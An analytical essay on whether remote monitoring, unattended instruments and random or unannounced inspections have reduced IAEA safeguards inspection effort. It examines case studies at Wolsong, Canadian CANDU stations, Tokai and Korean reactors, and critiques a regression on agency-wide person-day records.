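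The abstract of a later paper, *Improvement of Inspection Procedure for the Spent Fuel Transfer in Wolsong NPP* (Ahn and Jo, 2013), also fits this reading. Ahn and Jo write that the four Wolsong reactors took up 60% of yearly inspection work, and that the government wanted to free some of those inspectors for other tasks. The government decided to change its procedure for the transfers drastically, post an inspector to the site and add cameras at the ponds. These changes would have made little sense if the national inspectors had already stopped watching the transfers in person.

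Before the change, a campaign at unit 1 took an average of 72 person-days from the IAEA and 76 from the national inspectorate, 148 in total. If the IAEA saved 30 person-days per unit and the national inspectors saved none, the total would fall to 118. That would cut the IAEA's effort by about 42% but the combined effort by only 20%, before counting the mailbox work. The change saved the IAEA effort but gave South Korea a new task, at least until the government changed its own procedure.

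Wolsong remained a large part of the IAEA's work in South Korea. In 2001 the site accounted for about half of all inspection effort in the country, according to *Safeguards Inspection for CANDU Nuclear Power Plant* (2002). Park reports that in 2017 interim inspections and transfer campaigns at the four units still made up more than half of the IAEA's effort in the country.

This doesn't mean that the instruments failed, because a share can stay the same while the total falls, and inspections at other South Korean reactors had changed too. Fuel handling had also grown. In 2001 only unit 1 was transferring fuel, for about three months a year. By 2018 four units were each transferring fuel for about five months, a total of 20 months of transfers a year. At the old rate of 60–80 person-days for three months, standing inspectors would have needed roughly 400–530 person-days a year, more than the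 IAEA spent in the whole country in 2003. Much of the instruments' benefit probably came from avoiding that increase. The workload has eased a little since unit 1 closed permanently in 2019, a closure reported by World Nuclear News in *Canada-South Korea MoU to leverage used fuel experience*.

### Seals and containers in Canada

Canada has a much larger stock of CANDU fuel and a different bottleneck. Much of its spent fuel goes into large dry storage containers, and inspectors have to seal each one and check the seals later. Gao and Desta (2016), in *Enhancement of Safeguards Efficiency for CANDU Spent Fuel in Canada*, counted more than 2,000 containers, with more arriving every week. They considered metal and fibre-optic seals unsustainable in the longer term because applying and checking them took so much work.

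The simplest remedy was to set aside laydown areas, where loaded containers can wait so that an inspector can seal several in one visit. If a station fills two containers a week and one inspector spends a day each week sealing them, the work takes 52 person-days a year. If eight containers can wait and the inspector can seal all eight in a day, a visit every four weeks is enough and the total falls to 13. This requires no new sensor on the container, although the unsealed containers still need surveillance until the inspector arrives. It does not reduce the work of checking seals already in place, whose number grows with the stock.

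*Containment Verification Using 3D Laser Technology*, a paper from the European Commission's research service, describes a scanner that maps the surface of a nuclear container, with finer detail along the weld seams. The inspectorate stores this map securely and compares later scans with it to look for signs of tampering. Gao and Desta describe the technique as a future replacement for metal seals on the Canadian containers. Inspectors would no longer have to attach and replace seals, but they would still have to scan the containers.

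Seals were still in use nine years later. Ontario Power Generation's *2025 nuclear waste management event report* lists a broken IAEA seal on a dry storage container at its Pickering site in the third quarter of 2025. There appears to be no published count of the person-days that laydown areas or laser mapping have saved.

The third change resembles Wolsong more closely. Canada had relied on unannounced inspections of fuel loadings and transfers, about 30 a year at its CANDU stations. The IAEA now wants to add cameras and detectors under what it calls an equipment-based approach. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Implementation of the Revised State Level Approach for Safeguards in Canada* (2023) shows that the effect on visits differs from station to station. Point Lepreau, which has a single reactor, would get an underwater bundle counter, more cameras and a detector on the transport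 vehicle, and its unannounced inspections would end. The plans for the three larger stations included cameras and vehicle detectors but no bundle counter, and inspectors would still visit unannounced to verify the loading.

The most likely reason is that a detector on a vehicle can track a container but cannot count the fuel loaded into it, so an inspector has to count it at the pond unless an instrument there does. Wolsong kept its short-notice inspections even though it has cameras and gamma detectors at the loading table, so full instrument coverage allows the visits to end but does not guarantee that they will.

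Operators objected to the cost, to the extra handling of spent fuel and to connecting the IAEA's mobile units themselves. They also warned that engineering changes take two to three years to approve and that the whole project would take about five years. The IAEA changed its plans in response. *Canada's Experience with Safeguards-By-Design (SBD) for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (Kanasewich, 2024) puts the total cost at several million dollars and says the equipment "may reduce" the need for inspectors to attend. Canada's reactors entered service over about 20 years and differ in design, so each site needs its own equipment and installation work.

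If the project cost $3 million and eliminated all 30 unannounced inspections a year for 20 years, each avoided inspection would cost $5,000, not counting maintenance. If it eliminated only five a year, each would cost $30,000. Both figures are illustrative, but at costs like these, fewer visits alone would be a weak reason for the project. The regulator's case also includes effectiveness, since instruments can follow every transfer, which inspectors cannot do in 30 visits a year.

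Total effort in Canada may not fall much either, because the same revision of the IAEA's approach adds inspections by bringing back annual physical inventory verifications. Kent (2024), in *Canada's safeguards readiness for small modular and advanced reactors*, writes that the IAEA's effort in Canada fell significantly under integrated safeguards but is still the third highest of any state. The agency has resident inspectors in Toronto, within driving distance of several of the reactors, so avoiding an inspection there often saves a drive rather than a flight from Vienna.

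## Random inspections at the Tokai site and at Korean power reactors

At Wolsong, instruments replaced people who had watched a single operation. Most safeguards visits are more general checks, made at set intervals, that the declared material is still there. The IAEA began replacing many of these scheduled visits with random ones in Japan in 2004 and in South Korea in 2008. At Japan's Tokai plutonium site, the IAEA combined random inspections with remote monitoring, and inspection effort fell. At South Korea's light-water reactors, the IAEA removed most of the remote monitoring when unannounced inspections began, and effort rose slightly.

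### Dividing the Tokai site into sectors

The Tokai site, known as JNC-1 in safeguards documents, has a reprocessing plant and a conversion plant that turns the separated plutonium solution into powder. Two more plants make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel from plutonium and uranium. *The site approach* (Kikuchi, Iso and colleagues) explains that Japan and the IAEA chose Tokai for a new approach because it used so many of the inspection person-days spent in Japan. A three-year test of the approach began in August 2008.

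The timeliness goal for separated plutonium at Tokai stayed at one month, so the IAEA could save effort only by meeting that goal with less work.

The new approach groups material into sectors by form rather than by plant. One sector includes the plutonium solution in the reprocessing plant's product tanks and the conversion plant's feed tanks. Another covers the MOX powder stored at the conversion and fuel plants. If inspectors checked each plant on a different day, an operator could hide a shortage at one by borrowing the same kind of material from the other. Checking the whole sector at once makes that much harder.

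Unattended instruments measure most of what moves between sectors, and resident inspectors measure nearly all the rest. At the larger fuel plant, a crane carries each canister of plutonium powder past a neutron detector that measures how much plutonium is inside. A camera reads the canister's number, and a sensor records its direction. *Integrated Safeguards for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF)*, by Nagatani, Asano and colleagues, dates the first version of this system to 1988. Since 2005, the system has also sent its data to the inspectors' office.

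Under near-real-time accountancy, the operators declare their flows and stocks frequently, for example every week. Inspectors take the previous stock, add receipts, subtract shipments and compare the result with the operator's newly declared stock. A weekly calculation can reveal missing material sooner than a monthly one, and the flow instruments give inspectors independent figures for receipts and shipments.

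Inspectors still have to confirm that the declared stock exists. They do this 30 to 36 times a year, on random days and in random sectors, with about two hours' notice.

### What the operator expected at the fuel plant

The Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which runs the site, published a detailed forecast for the larger fuel plant. The table combines figures from Nagatani and colleagues with those in a presentation by Asano, Takahashi and colleagues, *Integrated Safeguards (IS) for MOX Fuel Facilities*.

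| | Scheduled inspections | Random inspections (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Interim inspections per year | 11 | Fewer than 10 |
| Person-days per interim inspection | 14 | 2 |
| Person-days for all interim inspections | 154 | Up to 20 |
| Person-days for the physical inventory verification | 25–30 | 25–30 |
| Days the plant stops for inspections | 25 | 3 |

The plant's total inspection effort, including the inventory verification, would fall by almost three-quarters. Almost all of that reduction would come from smaller inspections, because the number of visits would hardly change. Ten inspections at the old rate of 14 person-days each would still take 140 person-days. The forecast assumes that two inspectors will check part of the plant in one day, whereas a team used to check all of it over two days.

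The old inspections were so large partly because the operator prepared for them. It stopped production, cleared material out of the glove boxes (sealed cabinets with built-in gloves) and put it in intermediate storage, where inspectors could count it. Nagatani and colleagues estimate that the operator spent more than twice as many person-days on this support work as the inspectors spent inspecting.

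A random inspection has to fit around production. Inspectors notify the operator at 8:30, half an hour before material starts to move, and receive an inventory list within 20 minutes. By 9:00 they have chosen the items to measure. They first measure any items the plant needs that day, so that work on them can resume soon afterwards. If an item they choose is already in a glove box, they set up portable cameras around it and measure it when processing ends.

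The plant would gain 22 days of production a year, about a month of normal operation. This may have mattered more to the operator than the inspectors' person-days.

The forecast also suggests that the instruments had saved little inspection effort without a change in the rules. The canister system had been measuring receipts and shipments without an inspector since the late 1980s, and cameras covered the stores. Inspectors still needed 154 person-days a year for interim inspections, because the one-month goal also applied to material being made into fuel. The large reduction depended on accepting a random check of part of the plant instead of a monthly check of all of it.

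### The 30% reduction

Kikuchi and colleagues report that national person-days at the site fell by about 30% compared with the old approach, but they do not give the underlying counts. For the IAEA, they say only that a similar reduction might be possible because the two inspectorates inspect together. That is plausible at Tokai, but joint inspections do not guarantee equal savings. At Wolsong, the IAEA needed fewer inspectors, while the national inspectors' work stayed the same.

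A site-wide fall of 30% is much less than the fall forecast for the fuel plant, most likely because inspectors remained stationed at the reprocessing plant. Remote monitoring data went to their on-site office and to the IAEA's regional office in Tokyo, so the new approach probably saved few flights from Vienna.

Two national inspectors also had to stand by in case the IAEA called a random inspection. Standby time doesn't count as person-days unless the inspector enters a facility, so the 30% may overstate how much staff time the change freed. National inspectors spent 462 person-days at two plutonium fuel plants and 661 at two reprocessing plants in 2002, according to a report by Japan's science ministry, *最近の我が国における保障措置の実施状況* (2003). Even if all of that work had been at Tokai, a 30% cut would have saved only about 340 person-days, while two people on standby for 240 working days a year add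 up to 480. They can do other work while they wait, but they have to stay near the site.

The ministry's annual safeguards report, *我が国における保障措置活動状況等について* (2008, and the 2009, 2010 and 2011 editions), also gives yearly totals for the whole country, which allow a rough check on the 30%.

| National person-days | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plants | 1,457 | 1,493 | 1,434 | 1,060 | 1,038 |
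| Other users, including Tokai's MOX fuel plants | 505 | 515 | 493 | 364 | 418 |
| Reactors | 530 | 491 | 564 | 687 | 599 |
| Uranium fuel and enrichment plants | 312 | 292 | 272 | 283 | 330 |
| Total | 2,804 | 2,791 | 2,763 | 2,394 | 2,385 |

The figures in the first two rows each fell by 29% between 2007, the last full year of the old approach, and 2009, the first full year of the new one. The combined total for the other two rows rose by 24%, so a general decline in Japanese inspections cannot explain the fall.

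The close match with 30% is probably a coincidence. The reprocessing row includes the much larger commercial plant at Rokkasho, which was not part of the new approach, and the row for other users includes many laboratories. If Tokai accounted for half of the roughly 2,000 person-days in the two rows in 2007, a 30% cut there would explain about 300 person-days of the 584 person-day decline. The ministry attributes the decline partly to integrated safeguards and partly to how much the reprocessing plants operated. Without separate counts for Tokai, we cannot tell how much each cause contributed.

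The same reports say that safeguards work as a whole was increasing. The ministry's examples include maintaining cameras and measuring equipment, and agreeing on procedures with the IAEA. The person-days in the table do not include these tasks.

### Later figures from Japan

The IAEA extended the approach to the Oarai research site in 2010. In *Experience of Integrated Safeguards Approach for Large-scale Hot Cell Laboratory*, Miyaji, Kawakami and colleagues expected inspection person-days to fall by about a third across the site and by almost half at its experimental reactor, Joyo. But they expected them to rise from five a year to six at the laboratory that examines Joyo's used fuel.

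The laboratory had needed only three interim inspections a year, each taking one person-day, so there was little to cut. A longer timeliness goal eliminated them, but the new approach added about three random checks on fuel shipments and at least one to look for undeclared activities. The laboratory's staff still expected to benefit. They used to spend an average of 52 work-days preparing for each of four inspections, or 208 a year. Under the new approach they expected to spend 52 on the inventory verification and at least 24 on sending information in advance, a total of about 76, not counting time on standby.

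National totals have fallen further since then. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority counted 1,954 person-days of inspection in 2025, 18% fewer than in 2010. Reprocessing plants accounted for 717, down from 1,038, but Tokai's reprocessing plant was being decommissioned by then and Rokkasho was still unfinished. Person-days in the "other users" category, which included Tokai's fuel plants, rose from 418 to 608. Too much changed over those 15 years to tell from either figure whether the savings at Tokai lasted.

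Japan still requires more IAEA inspection effort than any other country. In a briefing for operators, *保障措置実施に係る事業者連絡会* (2026), the authority's secretariat says Japan accounts for more than 20% of all IAEA inspection person-days. The secretariat expects more work at Rokkasho and has added inspector posts. It also says the IAEA plans to revise its approach to Japan.

### South Korea's first reduction in 2008

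South Korea moved to integrated safeguards on 1 July 2008. According to Yeo, the IAEA expected the change to reduce its total inspection effort in the country by about 50%, and the change saved about 30 person-days in the first six months.

That looks like less than the forecast. If effort just before the change was still at its 2003 level of 313 person-days a year, a 50% cut would have saved about 78 person-days by December. The actual saving was 19%. But effort may have changed after 2003, and six months is a short period to judge by because many inspections happen only once a year. Yeo does not give the total from which the IAEA calculated the saving.

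The change in the timeliness goal might explain all 30 person-days. Yeo lists interim inspections every three months under the old rules. Under the new ones, each power reactor had a 20% chance per year of a random interim inspection, with 24 hours' notice. If 20 reactors, about as many as South Korea had at the time, each used to have three interim inspections a year besides the inventory verification, the expected number would fall from 60 a year to 4. At one person-day each, the IAEA would save 28 person-days in six months. This estimate may be too high, because Yeo's text suggests that only the national inspectors kept strictly to the quarterly schedule.

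National inspectors and operators gained less. In *Integrated Safeguards at KAERI-Daejeon Site*, Kim and Lee (2008) expected IAEA inspections at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's Daejeon site to fall from 16 to 8 a year, but national inspections to rise from about 16 to about 20. The institute also had to take its own inventory four times a year instead of once and send the IAEA regular information in advance. It replaced its paper records with an online accounting system so it could produce an inventory list quickly for a random inspection.

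### Removing remote monitoring from Korean reactors

In 2014 South Korea was still the fifth most expensive country for the IAEA to inspect. A revised approach took effect in September 2015, and unannounced inspections officially began at light-water reactors in May 2016, after a year of trials. Shin's *Unannounced Safeguards Inspection and its Efficiency Assessment* describes what changed and compares person-days before and after.

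The IAEA removed the remote monitoring equipment from these reactors and now installs it only while the core is open for refuelling. For the rest of the cycle it relies on unannounced inspections, in which inspectors must reach the agreed points within two hours. The IAEA also stopped telling South Korea how likely an inspection was. The old procedures gave the probability as 20%, but the new frequency is in an annual plan that the agency does not disclose.

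Average inspection effort at the light-water reactors rose from 49 to 53 person-days a year, although the IAEA had expected a large gain in efficiency. The number of areas under inspection stayed fairly stable. Shin also reports the person-days spent on random interim inspections and on the unannounced inspections that replaced them.

| Random interim inspections | Person-days | Unannounced inspections | Person-days |
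|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 4 | 2016 | 5 |
| 2013 | 3 | 2017 | 5 |
| 2014 | 3 | 2018 | 7 |
| 2015 | 3 | 2019 | 6 |
| Average | 3.25 | Average | 5.75 |

The average rose by 2.5 person-days, about 63% of the total increase of 4. Because Shin rounds the two totals to whole numbers, the true increase could be between 3 and 5, and the share between 50% and 83%. The remaining 1.5 person-days or so must come from other inspections, mainly the inventory verifications.

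Annual inspection person-days can vary without any change in policy. Refuelling does not follow the calendar year, so some years have more inventory verifications than others. If each verification takes two person-days, two extra refuellings in a year would add four person-days. The rise in surprise visits is more convincing, since every year after the change had more of them than any year before it.

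If the IAEA was counting on fewer person-days, its hopes were unrealistic, because random interim inspections took up less than 7% of effort at these reactors before the change. Abolishing them without a replacement would have saved only about three person-days a year.

For the same reason, removing the data links could not add much. South Korea had about 20 light-water reactors in these years, so 49 person-days is only about 2.5 per reactor. Japan had reached a similar level. ATOMICA, a Japanese online encyclopaedia of nuclear energy, reports in *軽水炉を対象とする保障措置* (2006) that integrated safeguards reduced IAEA inspections from six a year per light-water reactor to about 2.4, each taking one or two person-days.

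The Korean study does not isolate the effect of remote monitoring, because the IAEA removed the equipment and introduced unannounced inspections at the same time. South Korea's heavy-water reactors and fuel factory could have served as a rough comparison group, since their inspection rules hardly changed, but Shin gives no person-days for them. Still, permanent remote monitoring had probably not been preventing many inspections, since person-days rose by only 4 a year across the whole fleet after it was removed.

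Person-days also leave out much of what the change cost or saved. The IAEA no longer had to maintain permanent equipment at each reactor or review its data all year, but somebody now had to install cameras for every refuelling and remove them afterwards. The IAEA also stopped verifying a reactor's design during the inventory verification, which may require extra trips. Shin compares only person-days, so the IAEA may have saved money even though inspections increased.

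South Korea took on more work in any case. National inspectors began inspecting separately from the IAEA instead of alongside it, and the government sent inspectors to an office at each light-water reactor site. Operators had to change their entry rules and keep staff, documents and equipment ready for inspectors who might arrive at any time. Shin concludes that the operators' workload clearly rose and asks whether easier access has weakened security at the plants. There appear to be no published yearly totals for these reactors after 2019.

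### When a surprise visit can replace a data link

Little happens to the fuel at a light-water reactor between refuellings. If someone removed an assembly from the pond, it would probably still be missing when inspectors arrived, because two hours is very little time to return it in a shielded container. A surprise visit can therefore detect much the same violation as a camera.

Surprise visits are less likely to detect the removal of a spent fuel assembly than a working camera, which covers the pond all year. If each visit takes one person-day, the figures for about 20 reactors imply that the yearly chance of a visit at any one reactor rose from roughly 16% to 29%. The IAEA could accept this lower coverage because the timeliness goal for spent fuel had become one year, and the inventory verification would normally reveal a missing assembly by then. During refuelling, many assemblies move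 within a few weeks and a single visit would miss most of the activity, so the IAEA uses cameras again.

Under Japan's 2004 rules, operators had 24 hours' notice of a random interim inspection, long enough to hide some violations. According to ATOMICA, the IAEA solved this problem with cameras that continually record over their old pictures, so that inspectors can see what happened after they gave notice. With only two hours' notice there is much less to record, so the IAEA can give shorter notice instead of using a camera.

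Japan kept interim inspections every three months at reactors that use MOX fuel, and ATOMICA mentions remote data transmission as an option that would make those visits unnecessary. A data link could replace four visits a year at these reactors, compared with an occasional visit at an ordinary light-water reactor.

Random inspections would be a poor substitute for instruments at Tokai, where plutonium moves through the plants as powder and solution. Asano and colleagues' plan of the site shows seven sectors. If the IAEA makes three random inspections a month and each sector is equally likely to be chosen each time, a particular sector has only about a 37% chance of being visited that month, which is too low to meet a one-month timeliness goal. The flow instruments and weekly accounts have to cover the rest of the time, and inspectors use their visits to check whether the accounts match the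 material. Kikuchi and colleagues likewise doubt that random inspections alone could assure timely detection at a large plutonium plant.

The IAEA made the same distinction within South Korea, removing data links from power reactors while adding one at HANARO, a research reactor in Daejeon whose cameras had previously stored their pictures on site. Shin gives no reason, but HANARO belonged to a category of more closely watched facilities. Under the 2008 rules, it had a 50% chance of a random inspection each year, compared with 20% for a power reactor.

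Remote monitoring can also make up for inspections being less random. The random inspections at Tokai's conversion plant suited a period when the plant was not processing material. In 2014 the operator restarted it to turn the remaining plutonium solution into powder, because the solution carried a risk of hydrogen explosions. *Operator's Contribution on the Improvement of RII Scheme against the Process Operation* (Ishiyama, Mukai and colleagues, 2016) describes how the IAEA and Japan agreed to inspect on fixed days during this work. To compensate, they added remote monitoring and near-real-time accountancy, and the operator supplied more data. Inspectors needed no extra person-days, but the operator's workload rose.

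## Agency-wide records of inspection days and data links

At individual sites, the IAEA's savings from remote monitoring ranged from none at South Korea's light-water reactors to about 60 person-days in one autumn at Wolsong. If savings like Wolsong's were common, they should show up in the agency's worldwide totals. In its annual report for 2010, the IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days of inspection that year.

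The 277 person-days equal roughly one day a year per inspector, since the agency had about 270 inspectors around 2020. They were also a small share of all inspection effort. The agency spent about 13,000 calendar days in the field in 2014, but that figure includes travel and rest, so its person-days of inspection were probably fewer. If the total were 10,000 person-days, 277 would be 2.8% of it. The share would reach 5% only if the total were about 5,500 or less.

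The 277 is an estimate, because someone at the agency had to judge how often inspectors would have visited each facility without its data link.

A few busy sites could have produced much of the total. The 60 person-days saved at two Wolsong units in 2006 equal more than a fifth of the 2010 estimate of 277, and the same saving per unit at all four units would equal 43%. The estimate may not include Wolsong, where the saving also depended on detectors and short-notice inspections. But if savings are that concentrated, the average saving per monitored facility would be a poor guide to what one more data link would save.

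### More data links and more days in the field

The number of data links has grown since then, but time in the field has not fallen. The table combines figures from an IAEA brochure for 2018, an IAEA summary for 2023 and the IAEA annual report for 2024.

| | 2018 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar days in the field | 13,612 | 14,302 | 14,777 |
| Facilities with remote data transmission | 137 | 165 | 167 |
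| Surveillance cameras | 1,563 | 1,376 | 1,359 |

From 2018 to 2024 the number of facilities with data links rose by 22%, and days in the field rose by 9%.

These totals cannot show whether the links saved time, because the workload was also growing. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards rose by nearly a quarter between 2010 and 2018, and both material and facilities were still increasing in 2024, according to the IAEA. An agency with more work than its inspectors can do will send any inspector freed at one plant to another plant. Its total field days then depend mainly on how many inspectors it can afford, and time saved at one plant shows up as extra work elsewhere.

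Field days can also rise without any more inspection. Nuclear Engineering International reported more than 14,500 field days for 2021, but over 2,000 of those were pandemic quarantine. The agency carried out only 19 more verification activities in 2024 than in 2023, up from 3,136 to 3,155, yet it spent 475 more days in the field. Longer journeys or larger teams could explain the difference.

In 2025 the number of verifications fell by at least 5%. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports agency figures of nearly 3,000 verifications and nearly 1,400 cameras for that year. The drop is not good evidence of greater efficiency. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA could not verify previously declared material at several Iranian facilities in 2025. An expansion of integrated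 safeguards is also unlikely to explain the drop, because the number of states with a broader conclusion stayed at 75.

The agency could still add many more data links. In 2024 it had cameras at 231 facilities but data links at 167, so at least 64 facilities with cameras had no link. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the agency approved routine data transmission at light-water reactors in the United Arab Emirates. It had begun removing links from South Korea's light-water reactors about ten years earlier.

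### A regression on the agency's records

In 2024 a doctoral student at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who also worked at Sandia National Laboratories, tried to separate these influences statistically. The student modeled the IAEA's total person-days of inspection in each year from 1980 to 2022 using linear regression, which estimates how much one quantity changes with each of several others while the rest stay the same.

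Four of the explanatory variables measure workload: the amount of nuclear material under safeguards, the number of facilities, the number of enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the number of states with an additional protocol. Three others measure possible sources of savings: remote data streams, states under integrated safeguards, and governments' voluntary contributions. The eighth is the calendar year, which accounts for general growth.

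Facilities sent an average of between 11 and 12 data streams each in 2024. The historical series is patchy because the IAEA sometimes counted remote monitoring by facility, sometimes by state and sometimes by system, and skipped some years. The study filled single missing years with the average of the years on either side and left longer gaps blank.

It then compared three models.

| Model | Variables included | Change in person-days per added state under integrated safeguards | Change in person-days per added data stream |
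|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All eight | −176.4 | About +2.5 |
| Best score | All except the number of facilities | −177.7 | About +2.5 |
| Simplest | Additional protocols, integrated safeguards, year | Negative and large | Not included |

The "best score" model has the lowest Akaike information criterion, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra variables. The author reached the simplest model by repeatedly removing the least significant variable until all the remaining ones were statistically significant.

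Integrated safeguards were associated with fewer person-days in all three models, as the author had expected. Data streams were associated with more person-days in two models and dropped out of the third. The author found this hard to explain, since data links are supposed to move work from the field to headquarters, and suggested that inspectors might be using the freed time for other field tasks. Voluntary contributions had no clear effect on person-days.

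As a robustness check, the author repeated the analysis with the number of inspections in place of person-days. Neither integrated safeguards nor data streams had a significant effect once the model included workload. The additional protocol was associated with more person-days in the main analysis but with fewer inspections in this one. The author described this result as surprising, though the two findings could both be true if inspections became less frequent but longer.

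Integrated safeguards became significant again only when the author removed the workload variables, and each added state was then associated with about 10 fewer inspections. Data streams were still associated with slightly more inspections. The models without workload variables explained little of the variation from year to year. They are also a weak check because they omit the number of facilities, an obvious reason for the agency to make more inspections.

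The models in the check may not cover the same years. The one with the best score explained 59% of the variation in inspections, while the simplest explained 92% with only three variables. On identical data, the simplest model would have scored better. The likely reason for the mismatch is missing data, since a model usually leaves out any year in which one of its variables is missing.

### Multiplying the coefficients out

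The coefficients imply large savings when multiplied by the number of states and data streams. In 2022 the IAEA applied integrated safeguards in 69 states. At 176 person-days per state, that would save about 12,100 person-days a year. The agency spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, including travel and rest, so its inspection effort without integrated safeguards would have been nearly double or more.

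The supposed average saving of 176 person-days is implausible for a single state. South Korea has one of the larger nuclear programmes under safeguards, and the IAEA spent 313 person-days there in 2003. Halving that, as the IAEA hoped to do, would have saved only about 157.

Many states could not save nearly that much. The IAEA lists 71 states under integrated safeguards in 2024, of which 18 had small quantities protocols, a simplified arrangement for states with little or no nuclear material. Inspectors spend few days in those countries, so there is little inspection effort to cut.

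The data stream coefficient is no more plausible. The IAEA was receiving about 1,790 streams in 2022, and at 2.5 person-days each they would have added about 4,500 person-days of inspection. At the 2024 average of 11.5 streams per facility, connecting one facility would add 29 person-days a year. When the IAEA removed the links from South Korea's light-water reactors, annual effort across the whole fleet rose slightly, by 4 person-days, instead of falling.

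The additional protocol makes the problem worse because its coefficient is about as large as the one for integrated safeguards but has the opposite sign. In 2022, 140 states had a protocol in force, which at 176 person-days each would have added about 24,600 person-days. Adding the supposed effect of the data streams and subtracting that of integrated safeguards leaves a net increase of about 17,000, more than the agency's total days in the field. The full model can match the real totals only if its other terms subtract thousands of person-days.

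This matters for policy because the study recommends a temporary budget increase to bring more states to a broader conclusion. At the end of 2025, the agency was still evaluating 63 states that had an additional protocol. Taken literally, the coefficient implies that moving all of them to integrated safeguards would save another 11,100 person-days. In 2024, 44 of the 61 such states had small quantities protocols, so most of any real saving would have to come from the other 17. The study notes that states with large nuclear programmes have the most to save.

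### Why the estimates are so large

The regression has at most 43 years of data, only some of which are relevant. The IAEA began remote monitoring in 1998 and integrated safeguards in 2001, so integrated safeguards vary only in the last 22 years. The number of additional protocols also rose over those years, and the two counts are linked because a state needs an additional protocol before it can come under integrated safeguards.

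When two variables rise together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to an effect. If the protocols and integrated safeguards together added about 500 person-days in 2022, each of the 140 protocols could have added 10 person-days while each of the 69 states under integrated safeguards saved 13. Each protocol could also have added 90 while each of those states saved 175, with almost the same net result. Only the few years in which the two counts moved differently can show which pair of figures is closer to the truth.

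Other work increased over the same period. After the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the agency had to monitor items such as stored centrifuge parts, which it does not normally inspect. The regression has no variable for this extra work, and none for plants that make mixed-oxide fuel, because the published records do not separate those plants from ones that make low-enriched fuel, which need much less inspection.

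The agency also tends to install data links where there is most to inspect, which could produce a positive coefficient even if every link saves time. Japan is building a large mixed-oxide fuel plant, and the IAEA's draft plan for it relies heavily on unattended instruments with data links. When the plant opens, both data streams and person-days will probably rise. In a regression on worldwide totals, that would look like more evidence that links add work, although the plant might need far more inspectors without them.

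Worldwide totals also do not distinguish between states. Japan accounts for more than 20% of the IAEA's person-days, so the year Japan came under integrated safeguards mattered far more than the year a country with one research reactor did.

The paper's explanation, that inspectors reuse the freed time, is plausible but incomplete. If inspectors spent every saved day at another facility, the total would stay the same and the coefficient would be close to zero. The coefficient would be positive only if something else added inspections as data links spread, such as new plants or the work in Iran.

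A more reliable test would compare the change in person-days at each facility after it gained a data link with the change at similar facilities without one. The IAEA must have most of these figures, since its safeguards agreements set inspection limits for each facility, but it publishes only totals.

### Several hundred days at light-water reactors

*Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (Cooley and colleagues, 2022) gives a more believable figure for integrated safeguards. It estimates that the IAEA saved "several hundred days of inspection" at light-water reactors by ending quarterly inspections.

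A rough calculation from the Japanese figures supports this. Inspections per reactor fell from six a year to about 2.4. At one or two person-days per inspection, that saved 3.6 to 7.2 person-days per reactor each year, or 360 to 720 for an illustrative 100 reactors. Xerri and Nackaerts's estimate of 5% of all person-days would also come to several hundred.

These estimates are not fully independent, since each depends on the same change in the timeliness goal. But they all come to several hundred person-days, while the regression implies about 12,100. Savings at other types of plant would have to total more than 11,000 person-days to close that gap, and the largest published example, at Tokai, is far too small.

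The reactor estimate is also of the same order as the 277 person-days that the IAEA credited to remote monitoring in 2010. Adding the two figures may count some visits twice.

### New plans for each state

The IAEA has since revised how it plans inspections in states with a broader conclusion. Its staff identify the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon, such as diverting spent fuel to a secret reprocessing plant. They estimate whether each route would take up to two years, two to five years, or five years or more. Routes that are faster or involve more sensitive material receive more checks.

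Staff then set a target for detecting each step along a route and decide which inspections would meet it. They try to cover several targets in one visit and consider how close facilities are to each other. This could reduce travel without new equipment, for example if one trip served two neighbouring plants.

By June 2025 the IAEA had written or updated such plans for 45 states. It reports that they had "a very limited impact" on the overall number of field activities. The expected yearly number stayed the same or fell in almost all of these states and rose slightly in a few.

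The total stayed roughly constant partly because the agency had to fit the new plans within its existing resources. The comparison also covers only the expected number of activities, not the number of inspectors or the length of their stays, so person-days could have changed more than the number of visits. Still, the new method has mainly moved inspections towards more sensitive material, and the agency is counting on better technology and random inspections for further gains.

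### Work that person-days leave out

The safeguards department had 848 staff in 2023, about three times the number of inspectors around 2020. Inspection person-days exclude much of the work done by staff who are not inspectors, including a large part of the work that data links create.

If each of the agency's 1,359 cameras took a picture every ten minutes, an interval chosen only for illustration, they would produce about 196,000 pictures a day. Most would show an unchanged room, but a reviewer would still have to check them to confirm that.

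Reviewing the data from a link can take more staff time than the link saves. In an invented example, a data link removes three inspections a year at a reactor, each with one day on site and two days of travel. The agency saves three person-days of inspection, or nine days including travel. If a reviewer in Vienna then spends two hours a week on the data, the review takes 104 hours, or 13 working days, a year. The agency records fewer inspection days, but its staff spend four more days a year on the reactor than before. The real difference would be smaller, because inspectors would have reviewed some of the same pictures during their visits.

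Technicians also travel to maintain the IAEA's equipment, and the agency has built software to plan these trips. It reports that its cameras, seals and detectors were more than 99.9% reliable in the year to June 2025, which it attributes to backup components and preventive maintenance, both of which cost money. The agency calculates reliability as the share of uses without a failure, so the figure does not measure how long a failure leaves a gap in the record.

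Data links warn the agency of failing instruments and now also let it verify which of its devices are installed at a site, a check inspectors used to make in person. The work saved may not show up in person-days either.

In June 2025 the safeguards department's register listed about 55,600 items of equipment, bought for more than €259 million. The items include computers and laboratory instruments as well as monitoring equipment. If the average item lasted ten years, replacing them would cost about €26 million a year, or 16% of the department's regular budget in 2023. The agency expects replacement needs to start exceeding past contributions in the late 2020s.

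Canada's plan to use more instruments at its CANDU reactors has run into the same problem. By mid-2025 the agency had finished installing cameras at one site but was still discussing costs and funding for equipment at others.

### Software that reviews the pictures

The IAEA is trying to reduce review time with image-recognition software trained to identify particular objects, such as a container for moving fuel. The software picks out the pictures that show them, so a reviewer can concentrate on those instead of going through the whole recording.

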